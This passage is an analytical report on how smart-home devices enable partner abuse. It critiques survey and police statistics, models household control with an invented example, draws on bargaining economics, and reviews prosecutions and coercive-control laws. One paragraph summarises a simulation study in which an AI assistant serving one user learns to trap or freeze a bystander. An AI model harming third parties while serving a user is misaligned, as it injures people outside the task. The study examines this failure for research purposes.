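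Leonie Tanczer, who led the interviews with British support workers, says in IT-Online's *Tech enables abuse in the form of stalking and doxing* (2026) that people have no shared understanding of what technology abuse includes, so many experiences go unnamed and the scale of the problem is hard to measure. She was commenting on a global survey by Kaspersky, in which 8.5 per cent of respondents reported digital stalking and 5.4 per cent reported that someone had published their private details. Kaspersky sells security software, so it has an interest in the subject.

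### People with smart devices

Moh, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, asked about home devices but not phones or computers. They first asked 100 Americans open-ended questions and sorted the incidents into ten kinds, from watching films on someone's television to monitoring someone's activities. In July 2022 they showed this list to a demographically representative sample of 483 people, who ticked what others had done with their devices in the past five years and what they had done with other people's.

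Of the 483 people in the sample, 224 had experienced unauthorised use, meaning use without the owner's explicit permission. The paper gives this as 43 per cent, but 224 out of 483 is 46 per cent, and the paper's own subtotals add up to 224. Of the 483, 64 had no smart device at home. If none of them was among the 224, the rate among people with devices would be about 53 per cent.

Most of this use had little to do with abuse. Of the 224 people, 182 described use with implicit permission, such as a friend putting on music without asking. Entertainment was the most common of the ten kinds, with 246 of the 985 incidents, followed by changing settings (150) and setting off something unwanted, such as an alarm (145).

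Moh and colleagues therefore also counted "misuse", which they defined as unauthorised use that left the owner uncomfortable or upset. At least 19 per cent of participants had experienced it, and the true share could be higher because the researchers asked each person for details of only one incident. But the definition is broad enough to include incidents that don't look like technology abuse. One participant, for example, was extremely uncomfortable that a pet sitter had used the smart TV. Another participant's account does look like abuse. Their partner got hold of the login for a Ring doorbell and watched them come and go, then revealed the surveillance by speaking through the device to scare them.

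The researchers also tested which features of an incident went with more discomfort. When somebody had used the device for monitoring, the odds of greater discomfort were about 58 times as high as when somebody had used it for entertainment, although the plausible range ran from 7 to 552, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Whether the other person was a spouse or partner made no clear difference, possibly because the sample contained few frightening partners. Moh and colleagues didn't set out to recruit from abusive households, and they warn that a survey of this size will miss rare and severe cases.

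A bigger problem for measuring smart-home abuse is that the survey asked owners what other people had done with their devices. In many cases from the interviews and web posts, the abuser was the owner. If a man watches his wife through a camera he bought and administers, she has nothing to report in the survey unless she thinks of the camera as hers too.

Sovacool, Furszyfer-Del Rio and Martiskainen (2021) surveyed 1,032 British householders about smart homes and held three focus groups with 18 people for *Can Prosuming Become Perilous?* They did not ask about domestic abuse, because they considered it inappropriate in a general survey or a group discussion, so the study gives no estimate of how common it is. In the survey, 60.5 per cent of men and 49.2 per cent of women said they had a good or very good idea of what smart systems are. The researchers infer that women could be more vulnerable.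 That is plausible, given what survivors say about partners who run the technology, but the survey measured how much people think they know, and some of the women who said they knew little had never used a smart device.

### Snooping and control

Surveys about phones show more clearly how common it is to look through a partner's private information. mobiFlip's *Fast jeder Zweite junge Erwachsene kontrolliert Partner-Handys* reports another Bitkom survey, of 1,449 people in Germany. Twenty-six per cent of respondents, and 43 per cent of those aged 16 to 29, had secretly searched a partner's phone. The most common reasons were curiosity, mistrust and suspected infidelity, much like those given on the infidelity forums.

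In the German survey, only 16 per cent said a partner had searched their devices, fewer than admitted searching a partner's. In the American survey, more people reported unauthorised use of their own devices (224) than admitted using someone else's (96), which Moh and colleagues attribute to reluctance to admit such behaviour. An obvious explanation for the German result is that people often don't discover secret searches. Surveys of victims will therefore probably undercount covert monitoring, and surveys of perpetrators will undercount behaviour they are ashamed of.

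Neither survey measures coercive control. Ten per cent of the German respondents had searched a partner's phone several times, which might meet the first part of the three-part test because the act recurs. The published results do not cover the other two parts, which are what the partner was no longer free to do and what they feared would happen if they objected. The 26 per cent includes both a person who looked once and never did it again and a man who goes through his wife's phone every night while she is asleep.

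### Survivors and police records

Some figures cover only people already known to have experienced abuse. Readers can easily confuse the share of technology abuse committed by partners with the share of partner abuse that involves technology.

In the Australian survey, 37 per cent of cases involved a current or former partner. The share is much lower in German police records. taz's *Digitale Gewalt in Beziehungen* reports nearly 30,000 victims of digital violence in 2024, with about one case in six involving a current or former partner. But police only know about the cases that people report. In the LeSuBiA survey, 2.4 per cent of the women affected by digital violence had reported it to the police, and fewer than 1 per cent of the men. If people are less likely to report a partner than a stranger, police records will understate the share involving partners.

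German police assume that the internet plays a part in about 13 per cent of partner-violence cases, according to the Netzpolitik article *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*. This is probably an undercount, because if a man tracks his wife's phone to a friend's flat and hits her there, the police may record only the assault.

The yearly totals for digital violence are hard to compare. junge Welt's *Abgehört und getrackt* gives 18,224 women and girls as victims in 2024, up 6 per cent. Libnanews' *Domestic violence* gives 31,221 for 2025, up almost 16 per cent. A 16 per cent rise from 18,224 would be about 21,100, so the two totals can't belong to the same series. Presumably the police widened the category or revised the earlier count. Libnanews also warns against adding the digital victims to the 179,940 victims of partner violence whom police recorded in 2025,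 since both figures can include the same online threat from a husband.

### Clients of support services

Support workers hear about a lot of abuse that never reaches the police. On 25 November 2026, Ein Team gegen digitale Gewalt, a German initiative that advises women's shelters and counselling centres on technology, published a survey of 175 professionals titled *Von Standort-Tracking bis Dickpics*. The professionals estimated that 51 per cent of their consultations in the previous four weeks had involved technology. They also reported what the abusers had done.

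*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), a digest of the survey, describes this as about half of the women who came for help. Netzpolitik's article describes it as about half of the conversations, and its headline as half of all violent partners. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because one woman may have several conversations in four weeks, and the survey doesn't cover violent partners whose victims never seek help. Not all of the abusers were partners, since the report's examples include relatives, friends, neighbours and people at work.

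For the methods, the initiative counted mentions per 100 consultations that involved technology.

| What the professionals mentioned | Mentions per 100 technology-related consultations |
|---|---|
| Getting into the woman's accounts or using her devices, all methods together | 91.2 |
| Linking her messaging app to the abuser's computer (one of those methods) | 24.3 |
| Bluetooth trackers | 6.3 |
| Smart-home devices | 3.2 |
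| Stalkerware | 2.8 |

The Chinese edition of the digest, *伴侶與家人之間的數位暴力與手機內建的檢查* (2026), explains that these figures are not percentages because one consultation can produce several mentions. If a woman's former husband has linked her messages to his laptop, knows her email password and picks up her phone when he collects the children, her consultation adds three mentions to the first row. The 91.2 mentions could therefore come from about 91 consultations with one mention each or about 30 with three each, and the total does not show how many consultations were involved. Netzpolitik's article nonetheless says that 90 per cent of cases involved this kind of access.

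The mistake matters less for items further down the table. The number of consultations in which an item came up can't exceed the number of times it was mentioned, so smart-home devices came up in at most about three of every 100 technology-related consultations. Technology came up in only half of all consultations, so smart-home devices came up in at most 16 of every 1,000 overall.

The survey counted home devices, and they came up slightly more often than stalkerware, which gets far more attention. I wouldn't make much of the difference between 3.2 and 2.8, because both are estimates from memory. Netzpolitik's article also describes the devices as tools for stalking, so it isn't clear whether a professional would have mentioned a man who only turned the heating down.

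The professionals' estimates could be too high or too low. Those with an interest in the subject or some training may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the figures. The initiative thinks the survey more likely understates the problem, because professionals can't report methods they don't recognise and clients may be too ashamed to mention them. Frauenhauskoordinierung (2026), the German shelters' coordinating body, also describes the lack of technical expertise as a challenge in shelter work. A thermostat or camera seems especially easy to miss, since the client may not have associated it with her partner either.

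### Why referrals can rise when abuse does not

Referrals to Refuge's technology-facilitated abuse and economic empowerment team rose 62 per cent, from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent. The News International gives the same 829 and 62 per cent, but alongside a record number of referrals in the last three months of 2025, so readers could take its figures to cover only that period. The Independent's version is clearer because it gives a total for each year.

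The two reports also disagree about younger women. The Independent says people under 30 make up 24 per cent of technology-related referrals, while The News International says referrals of women under 30 rose by 24 per cent. Neither report has enough detail to show which is right, so the figure is best not used.

Referrals could have risen by 62 per cent without any increase in abuse. If 10,000 women who could use the team's help experienced technology abuse in each of the two years, and the share who reached the team rose from 5.1 to 8.3 per cent, referrals would rise from about 510 to 830. Better training for refuge staff, a new question on an assessment form or a news story about smartwatches could raise that share. The team also works on economic empowerment, so some of the growth may have come from women with money problems.

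A service with no spare staff may also see the same number of people every year while abuse increases. The New York clinic helps about 160 people a year with one full-time employee, four part-time staff and roughly a dozen volunteers, according to IAPP's *privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse*. That number probably depends more on the clinic's staffing than on how common tech abuse is in New York.

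Police counts are also hard to interpret, especially when reported as percentages. Evans's *‘My ex-partner put spyware on my phone to track my every move’* reports that coercive-control cases involving a GPS device had risen by 1,034 per cent since 2018, based on data from 18 of the 44 police forces in England and Wales. A rise from three cases to 34 would give about the same percentage. Trackers have become cheap and common since then, so a real increase is likely, but officers have also become more used to recording coercive control, which had been a crime for only about two years in 2018.

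### Which figures isolate smart-home abuse by partners

None of them does. The closest ones each leave out something essential.

| Figure | Only partners? | Only home devices? | Shows a pattern of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 19% of Australian adults, ever | Yes | No | No |
| 20% of women and 13.9% of men in Germany, in five years | No | No | No |
| At least 19% of American adults, in five years | No | Yes | No |
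| 3.2 mentions per 100 technology-related consultations in Germany | No, though often partners | Yes | No |

The two figures of 19 per cent match by coincidence. The Australian figure covers partners who used any technology, and the American figure covers anyone who upset the owner of a home device. This report is concerned with the overlap between them, which could be large or tiny.

Home devices featured in at most 3.2 per cent of the German consultations. If the same share applied to the Australian cases involving partners, about 0.6 per cent of adults would have experienced smart-home abuse by a partner. This estimate is crude because it assumes that women who seek help in Germany resemble Australian adults in general, which they almost certainly don't, and that people recognise the abuse when it happens. Without those assumptions, the surveys are consistent with anything from a small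 fraction of 1 per cent to many times that.

A better survey would question people who have lived with both a partner and a connected device, whoever owned it. It would ask whether the partner had used the device to watch, disturb or shut them out, whether this kept happening, what they stopped doing as a result, and what they thought would happen if they objected. It would also need to give participants a safe way to answer, and to recruit a great many of them. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten cases, and the estimate could plausibly fall between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. At that rate, a survey the size of LeSuBiA would find about 150 cases, enough to begin comparing cameras with thermostats, or couples who live together with those who have separated.

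## When more control for the household means more power for one member

Most homes with connected devices contain no abuser, but one person usually runs the devices for everyone else. Studies of these ordinary homes show how someone can end up with most of the controls without meaning any harm. They also show what households gain from the devices, which interviews with survivors were not designed to measure.

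### Installers and passengers

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, interviewed 18 people who lived in shared smart homes and asked them short questions as they went about their days. The person who installed the devices had the most control and also played an outsized part in choosing and fixing them. Few participants voiced privacy concerns about the people they lived with, but most had brought the devices into the home themselves and so had the least reason to worry.

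*You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2022) reports that Geeng and Roesner traced many household tensions to differences in "power, agency, technical skill, and technical interest". Even differences in skill and interest, which seem harmless, can give one partner more control. The partner who enjoys gadgets reads the manual, picks the settings and deals with the faults, and after a year the other may not know how to change anything.

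Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, divide residents into "pilots", who introduce new functions to the home, and "passengers", who use whatever is there. They surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and held interviews. They found that this arrangement was common in shared homes and that pilots often ended up with more control than anyone else.

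A person can have permission to change a smart-home setting and still be a passenger, because they may never learn that the setting exists. A woman whom Apthorpe and colleagues interviewed didn't know whether her Amazon Echo stopped listening between commands. She was sure that the man she lived with had chosen whatever privacy settings there were, "but I don't know what they are". She trusted him, and nothing in the interview suggests she was wrong to, but she couldn't have checked.

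Sometimes the software prevents one member of a household from changing what another has set up. In *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose among the apps, speakers and switches that can operate the same device. The paper's slides quote a participant who said that if he adds a routine in the app for Tapo, a smart-home brand, his wife can't change it. He listed this among the nuisances of having too many apps, but for his wife it means that the lamp or heater follows his timetable until he edits it.

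### What households gain, and who gains it

Apthorpe and colleagues interviewed 13 people and then surveyed 508 Americans who lived with at least one other person and at least one connected device. Of the survey respondents, 49 per cent said the devices had improved their relationships at home, and 23 per cent said the devices had caused disagreements. One man had installed an Echo for his dying mother, who could no longer manage a telephone, so that she would hear his voice in the room. Another respondent put speakers on every floor and used them to talk to the children without shouting. A husband in the web study used the same sort of intercom function to eavesdrop on his wife.

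These results are weaker evidence about locks and thermostats than they seem. Three quarters of the respondents had a games console and 64 per cent had a smart television, but only 13 per cent had a smart thermostat and 13 per cent a smart security camera. Much of the reported benefit must have come from films, music and games, which don't let anyone control the locks or the heating.

One respondent said the family no longer argued about the temperature because the thermostat set it automatically. They may have agreed on a schedule that suited everyone, or one person may have programmed it and the others given up arguing. The survey had only one respondent from each household, so no one else in the family could say which had happened.

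Another respondent's husband installed smart bulbs and taped over all the light switches, so the family had to control the lights by speaking to Alexa. She wanted to switch them off silently when her young children fell asleep, and the speaker couldn't always understand the children. They argued about it a couple of times, but his excitement for a smart home prevailed, and she wrote, "Now I just deal with it."

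She doesn't describe any fear or threat, and the story doesn't meet the three-part test for coercive control, but it is a clear case of one member deciding how everyone else may use the house. Another man in the survey bought an Echo for music and returned it when he learned that his wife was nervous about it listening to them. Both husbands had the same power to install a device, but they differed in how much they cared about their wives' objections, and no product can guarantee that a husband will care.

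Only 12 per cent of respondents said that people in their household had disagreed about who should control the devices, and 9 per cent reported disagreements about who should have access. Fifteen per cent agreed that the devices added to tensions unrelated to technology. When one interviewee tried to talk to her fiancé about their phones, he would have Alexa play a song very loudly so that he couldn't hear her. This sometimes frustrated her and sometimes defused the argument.

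Fifteen per cent had used a device to monitor somebody's behaviour, but only 9 per cent said somebody in the household had monitored theirs. The secret phone searches in Germany followed the same pattern. Children probably account for much of the gap between the 15 and 9 per cent, since people in households of four to six were more likely to report monitoring than those in households of two. But adults can also be monitored without knowing it. One interviewee had thought the security cameras in his shared house were dummies meant to scare burglars. When he discovered that they were recording, the roommate who had installed them asked him not to tell anybody.

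Households most often settled disputes by discussing what use was appropriate. Changing the settings and agreeing not to use certain features were the next most common approaches. Anyone in the household can start a discussion, but someone who doesn't manage the devices may have to ask the person who does to change the settings.

The survey can't show whether the person who ran the devices benefited more than the others in the home, because Apthorpe and colleagues compared respondents by demographic group, not by who administered the accounts. The sample was also young, with 82 per cent under 45. The results support the modest claim that most people in shared homes find these devices pleasant or at least peaceful, and that a sizeable minority argue about them.

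### A house with two settings

An invented example can separate what a household gains from what each member gains. Two partners, A and B, share a house with two settings, the heating and the front-door lock. There are two situations, one where both partners are out and one where only B is at home. This gives four pairs of a setting and a situation, such as "the heating when only B is at home".

There are two things to find out for each pair: whether anyone in the household can act at all, and whether one partner has the final say, meaning they can lock the setting so that the other can't override it.

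With a dial on the wall and an ordinary bolt, nobody can adjust the heating or work the bolt while both partners are out. When B is at home alone, she can turn the heating up and bolt the door, and A can't interfere from his office. The household controls two of the four pairs, and B has the final say on both.

A then buys a smart thermostat and a smart lock and becomes the sole account owner. He can now warm the house before they get home, or let in a plumber. He can also change the temperature and operate the lock while B is inside, and can stop the wall controls from overriding his settings. The household controls all four pairs, but A has the final say on each.

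In a third version, A and B own the account jointly, and whoever is at home takes priority. When only B is at home, A cannot override her choice remotely. When both are out, either can operate the heating or the lock and reverse what the other has done.

| Arrangement | Pairs somebody can control | A's final say | B's final say | Pairs either can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
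| A is sole account owner | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint owners, with priority for whoever is at home | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When A takes over, the household's total rises from two to four, which looks like an improvement if the first column is read alone. Two of A's four pairs are new, because nobody could operate the house from a distance before, but he has taken the other two from B. The joint arrangement keeps the new abilities without that transfer, so remote control doesn't require B to lose anything.

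The result also holds when the times A is at home are included. The four situations (both out, only B in, only A in, both in) give eight pairs. Under manual controls, each partner has the final say on two, and when both are at home either can turn the dial back. Sole ownership gives A the final say on all eight. Under joint ownership, each partner again has the final say on two, and the household can now act on every pair.

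Real products are more complicated. Many smart locks have an inside knob that always works, so B could unlock the door and A could lock it again from his phone. Neither would then have the final say on that pair, so A would have the final say on three pairs and B still on none. B can also unplug the thermostat, though A would probably notice. And a system that gives priority to whoever is at home has to detect who that is. One husband in the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues had a Nest thermostat that used his wife's phone to detect whether anyone was home. When she was out and he was in, it went into its energy-saving mode and he had to override it.

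The count also gives every pair equal weight, though some matter more than others. Being unable to unlock the door from inside could be dangerous, while being unable to warm an empty house is an inconvenience, so counting B's loss as two out of four may greatly understate it.

### Adding a camera

Suppose the couple now put a camera in the hall, under the joint arrangement that worked so well for B. The camera's on-off setting adds two pairs, making six. B can switch the camera off when she is home alone. That gives her the final say on three pairs, one more than she had with the dial and the bolt, so by this measure she has more control over her home than ever.

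But A can also see what the camera records. If B leaves it on to deter burglars, he can see that she came home at four on Tuesday with a friend. He asks about the friend at dinner, and again the next week, until she stops inviting the friend over. No setting has changed, but she has lost some of her freedom to have visitors. If she switches the camera off, A can see that too and ask her about it.

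Fear can also make a final say worthless, as in the earlier example of the wife who sits in her coat rather than touch the dial. One could instead count only the pairs on which B can act without being punished. Her total would then be three in a peaceful house and perhaps none in a house where she is afraid, even though both have identical devices, accounts and settings. An engineer could work out the original count from the product, but only B could say which pairs she can act on without being punished.

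### An assistant that helps one person

One member can also lose control when nobody intends it. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built simple grid-like worlds in which an AI assistant helps one simulated person, the user, but not another, the bystander. The assistant isn't given either person's goal and learns to increase the user's "empowerment", roughly how much the user's actions affect where the user can end up. The user and the bystander don't compete, because each earns a separate reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on it at once. In the main example, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which traps the bystander, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. Yang and colleagues varied the positions of a key and the goal to make 110 layouts, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106. When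 they gave the assistant the power to freeze the bystander in place, it learned to do so more and more often. An assistant trained to raise both people's empowerment avoided the harm, increasing the bystander's in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and making no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The researchers designed the worlds around a bottleneck and tested no real people, so the experiment shows that such losses can occur without malice, but not how often they occur in homes.

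### The household as one decision-maker

A company that treats the household as a single customer will see only the first column of the table, where sole and joint ownership look identical. For decades, economists treated family budgets in much the same way, using "unitary" models in which a household behaves like one person with one set of preferences and one pool of money.

Economists offered two well-known justifications for treating a family as a single decision-maker. Paul Samuelson argued in 1956 that a family could act as one if its members agreed on how to weigh each other's welfare and divided their income accordingly. In the 1970s, Gary Becker argued that they didn't need to agree if one member, the "head", cared about the others and shared income with them. Even a selfish child would then do best by increasing the family's total income, since anything that reduced the total would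 also reduce what the head could share.

Becker's argument depends on the head of the family acting last. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1977 that the selfish child behaves well only if the head can respond afterwards by giving more or less. If the child acts last, the result can fail. Becker's family is therefore harmonious only because the person with the final say is assumed to be benevolent. A sole account owner also has the final say, but nothing in the product ensures that he is benevolent.

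Unitary models make the testable prediction that if partners pool their income, their spending should depend on the total and not on which of them receives it. An extra £20 should buy the same things whether it goes to him or to her.

Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown (1980) and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney (1981) proposed models in which husband and wife bargain. Each has a fallback, the level of wellbeing they could expect if they failed to agree, and neither accepts less than that. In the standard version, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, the couple choose the outcome that makes the product

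(A's wellbeing − A's fallback) × (B's wellbeing − B's fallback)

as large as possible. Anything that improves one partner's fallback moves the outcome in that partner's favour, even if the household's total stays the same.

Pierre-André Chiappori's "collective" model, published in 1988 and developed in 1992, assumes only that the couple don't waste anything, so that neither could be better off without making the other worse off. It doesn't specify how they bargain. The household then acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the two partners' wellbeing, with weights that can depend on who earns what, among other things. Nash bargaining is one special case, and a unitary household, in which the weights never change, is another.

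In 1997, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales tested the prediction about pooling using a British reform of the late 1970s. Before the reform, much of the state's support for children came as a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. The government replaced this with child benefit, which it normally paid to the mother, so support moved from one parent to the other within the same family.

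Lundberg and her colleagues compared what families spent on clothing before and after the reform. They chose clothing because it is one of the few household purchases that clearly belong to a man, a woman or a child. After the reform, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's, which shouldn't have happened if couples pooled their money.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the result. In 2005 Julie Hotchkiss found a similar shift in spending from men's to women's clothing among couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect, which is a serious objection to the comparison between husbands and wives. Jennifer Ward-Batts later studied the reform using records from individual households and again rejected income pooling. Although the British case is well known, it is therefore less decisive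 evidence for the bargaining view than its reputation implies, but it shows how to test whether control within a household matters separately from the household's total income.

Account ownership differs from money because B can spend £20 anywhere but can use a thermostat permission only on the thermostat. Still, when A becomes sole owner, he takes over the two pairs that B used to control, and a unitary model cannot represent that transfer.

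### What leaving would be worth

The fallback in these models is often life after separation, so the options a partner would have if she left affect how she is treated while she stays. Suppose living together gives A and B 100 units of wellbeing to divide, and each would have 20 alone. Staying together gives them 60 more units in total than parting, and under Nash's rule they split that gain equally, so each ends up with 50.

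Now suppose B would have nothing if she left, because A would keep the house and could still get into her accounts. The gain from staying together is now 80, which they split equally, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. A hasn't mentioned separation, and may not have thought about it, but B is less able to refuse him.

If leaving is dangerous, her fallback can be below zero. If it is −40, the gain from staying together is 120, so A gets 80 and B gets 20. She would then be only as well off living with him as she would have been alone if she could have left safely.

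Connected devices could lower B's fallback. If A keeps his access to them, moving out may not end the monitoring. If B has never managed the heating or the alarm, she has to learn how to use them or pay to replace them. Planning to leave also usually requires privacy, and if A can see when B goes out, she may not be able to visit a solicitor without his knowing.

Lundberg and Pollak argued in 1993 that for most couples who quarrel about housework, the realistic alternative to agreement is an uncooperative marriage in which each does the minimum, rather than divorce. The same seems true of a row about the thermostat. If the thermostat has a dial, the two can keep turning it up and down, but if A owns the account that controls it, the temperature stays where he set it. He can wait, so B gives way sooner, perhaps without an argument that either of them would remember.

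There is some evidence that making it easier to leave a partner protects people. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2006) studied American states that began to allow one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. They found that domestic violence and women's suicides fell in those states relative to others. The finding on violence rests on two national surveys, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but it fits the bargaining account, in which a man has more reason to treat his wife decently if she can leave.

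These models can make coercive control look more like an agreement than it is. They take the fallbacks as given and assume that both partners accept the result because they prefer it to the alternative. But an abusive partner can benefit by deliberately lowering the other's fallback through threats, isolation or control of her money. B's 20 units in the last calculation would count as an efficient bargain in Chiappori's sense because nothing is wasted, even though she is trapped.

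### The case for a single administrator

Someone has to install the updates, replace the batteries and work out why the lights have stopped responding. It makes sense for the partner who is good at this to do it, just as one partner may do the taxes or the cooking. Two administrators can accidentally undo each other's schedules, and each extra login is another that a stranger could steal. For most couples, having more than one administrator would probably make the house run worse without bringing them any closer.

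People also seem content to manage without formal protections. According to Apthorpe and colleagues' summary, *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) found that users wanted limits on who could change the configuration or operate devices in private rooms, but that trust, respect and convenience discouraged people from using such controls. A couple who get on well can agree that nobody turns off the bedroom lights from the office without needing an app to enforce it.

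This is a good argument for letting one person do the work, but it doesn't show that that person also needs the final say. A husband can keep the thermostat running well even if his wife is able to overrule him, and if they get on, she will rarely do it. If they don't, the right to overrule him may keep her from having to sleep in a cold bedroom.

The comparison with cooking and taxes also fails when the couple stop getting on. A woman who no longer wants to rely on her husband for those jobs can cook for herself and hire an accountant. But the account permissions they chose at setup stay the same when the relationship changes. If he is the sole account owner, she may need his cooperation to take over the heating, and he may refuse when she asks.

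Sole ownership of a household's smart devices is probably harmless in most cases. Fewer than a quarter of respondents in the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues reported any disagreement caused by their devices, and many of those disputes were about sharing. But such a survey counts a minor incident, such as a taped-over switch, the same as a serious one, such as a locked door. If sole ownership has no effect on 99 couples and helps to imprison one person, the average across all 100 households will look reassuring.

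Joint ownership can also be dangerous, because it protects whichever partner would otherwise have no control, and that partner may be the abusive one. If B owns the account and A is violent, making A a joint owner would give him new access to the lock and camera. The rule that favours the person at home helps B only while she is there. If A moves out but remains a joint owner, he can unlock the front door as soon as she leaves for work.

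## Court cases and laws on devices, accounts and cars

A restraining order can make an abusive partner leave the house but still leave him in control of its cameras, lights or locks. A few of the people Stephenson and colleagues interviewed had experienced this. The survivor with the Ring doorbell, who was living in the family home with the children during the divorce, asked why a restraining order shouldn't apply to smart devices too.

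Amazon had already refused to unlink the doorbell without the partner's password. When the survivor tried to put the smart light bulbs in their own name, they were told that a court would have to settle it in the divorce. Divorce courts mostly divide property by value, and used light bulbs are worth very little. The survivor needed to know who could operate the bulbs that night, but a property settlement might be a year away.

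Courts sometimes deal with a device directly, as when a judge obtained the thermostat code during a restraining-order hearing. In another case, a man barred by a court from the family home opened recordings from the Alexa speaker inside it and used the account to send deliveries there. According to the advocate who described the case, the police treated this as a breach, and he faced many more counts of bail jumping. In both cases, someone in authority happened to think of the devices. Stephenson and colleagues didn't check their participants' legal claims, and it is unclear whether the extra counts led to convictions.

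About half of the participants said many forms of this abuse aren't crimes in themselves. They knew of no law, for example, against a man looking at the feed from his own doorbell. One advocate thought such behaviour might support a restraining order, but only as a civil matter.

New York had already tried to close part of this gap. New York State Senate's *NY S07926* (2020), signed into law that November, lets a judge forbid someone from remotely controlling connected devices that affect the protected person's home, vehicle or property. The rule now appears in New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 530.12*. It clearly covers a man who turns off the protected person's heating from his new flat, but it may not cover one who only watches the hall camera, since he isn't obviously "controlling" anything.

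### The Cairns case

Ross and Catherine Cairns separated in 2016 after a long marriage, and he moved in with his mother nearby. Their house in Greater Manchester had an ELAN system that controlled the alarm, lights and heating from a tablet on the kitchen wall. Ross was the system's administrator, and Catherine mainly used it for the lights. In August 2017, she told her mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved him. Soon afterwards, he was in the house telling the children he was moving back in, and he repeated the conversation to Catherine.

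VICE reports that he later admitted using an app on his phone to listen through the system, though in court he said he had used it only for the lights and the television volume. In May 2018 the court convicted him of stalking and harassment. An appeal court later quashed the stalking conviction but upheld the one for harassment, and he was banned from contacting her for three years. VICE doesn't report the appeal court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the stalking conviction was quashed because the device evidence was too weak or for another reason.

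The case had better evidence than most because he had repeated her own words to her and the system kept a log. She switched off the tablet's camera and had an engineer change the password, but the log showed more remote connections that October. An ELAN spokesman thought the engineer had probably changed the password for the security system and missed the administrator account. Even a log like this may leave room for doubt. Neil White, who prosecuted the case, said shared internet addresses were one difficulty, because several people can appear in the records under the same address.

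White could not have charged Cairns with coercive control for what he did after the separation, because the English offence then covered former partners only if they still lived together. Parliament removed that condition in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, and the change took effect in April 2023.

### Later prosecutions

In most of the later cases, the device was one part of a wider pattern of control. The Irish Times' *Man who forced partner to carry doorbell camera jailed for five years* (2025) describes a man who made his partner keep a Ring doorbell with her at all times so he could watch her. He also installed a house alarm and withheld the code to restrict her movements, took her welfare payments, and did not let her have a phone. He pleaded guilty to coercive control and three assaults.

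Dublin People's *Suspended sentence for man who subjected his wife to coercive control* (2025) describes a case in which cameras inside and outside the home fed an app on the husband's phone. He was often away for work. The charge was based on his wife's isolation in the house and on her being told to stay inside. The cameras presumably mattered because they would have let him check from abroad whether she had obeyed.

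In England, Charles Linsey's wife agreed in 2022 to have a tracker on her phone to reassure him, according to Clark (2025), in *Man jailed for controlling and coercive behaviour towards wife*. He then used other tracking devices and broke into her accounts. Elworthy (2025), in *Five-year jail term for Cambridgeshire man who tracked wife’s every move*, adds that there were cameras throughout the home. She ended up spending most of her time in one room to avoid them. The judge sentenced him to five years, even though she had agreed to the phone tracker.

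Hidden equipment can leave physical evidence that a shared login does not. In Scotland, a woman who suspected that her former partner, Darren Querns, was recording her conversations unscrewed a wall socket. The Scottish prosecution service's statement, COPFS's *Domestic abuser jailed after hiding listening devices in ex-partner’s home*, reports that officers found four listening devices in her home, two with DNA matching his, and similar SIM cards at his home. He pleaded guilty, and the judge jailed him for 27 months. LBC's *Domestic abuser who bugged girlfriend's home and climbed drainpipe to watch her* (2024) reports that one of the two charges was a course of behaviour abusive of a partner or ex-partner.

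Courts can also respond to the same recording in different ways. The Nightly's *Husband uses robot vacuum to catch wife cheating then goes to jail* describes a husband who remotely switched on a robot vacuum, filmed his wife through it and used the footage in divorce proceedings. She had to pay him damages over an affair, but he later received five months in jail for secretly filming her.

These cases show that prosecutions are possible, but not how often they succeed, because newspapers and prosecutors publicise convictions more than abandoned complaints. In at least two of these cases, the defendant pleaded guilty, so the prosecution did not have to prove who had been watching or listening. Survivors with an ordinary shared account usually lack evidence of this.

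### What prosecutors must prove

England and Wales, Scotland and New South Wales each have an offence aimed at a pattern of abuse. It is set out in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 in England and Wales, the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 in Scotland, and section 54D of the Crimes Act 1900 in New South Wales, where it applies to conduct since July 2024.

| | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales |
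|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Partners, ex-partners and relatives | Partners and ex-partners | Partners and ex-partners |
| Behaviour | Repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour | Abusive behaviour on at least two occasions | Repeated or continuous abusive behaviour |
| State of mind | He knew, or ought to have known, that it would have a serious effect | He intended physical or psychological harm, or was reckless about it | He intended to coerce or control |
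| Effect | She feared violence at least twice, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life | A reasonable person would think harm likely | A reasonable person would think fear of violence, or a serious impact on daily life, likely |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 14 years | 7 years |

Suppose a husband repeatedly turns the heating down from his office while his wife is at home. In England the prosecution must show how this affected her, so her evidence about sleeping in her coat or being afraid to touch the dial is central. In Scotland the prosecution doesn't have to show that she actually suffered harm. In New South Wales it must prove that he meant to control her, and he may say he was saving money. A thermostat log showing that the temperature fell after every argument could help rebut that claim.

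Covert watching fits the English offence as poorly as it fits the three-part test, because the victim feels fear only once she discovers it. The Scottish and New South Wales offences avoid that problem because they are based on the likely effect of the behaviour. All three offences allow some form of defence that the behaviour was reasonable. A man who says he installed cameras to guard against burglars or watch the baby would probably use it, but in England he can't if he made her fear violence.

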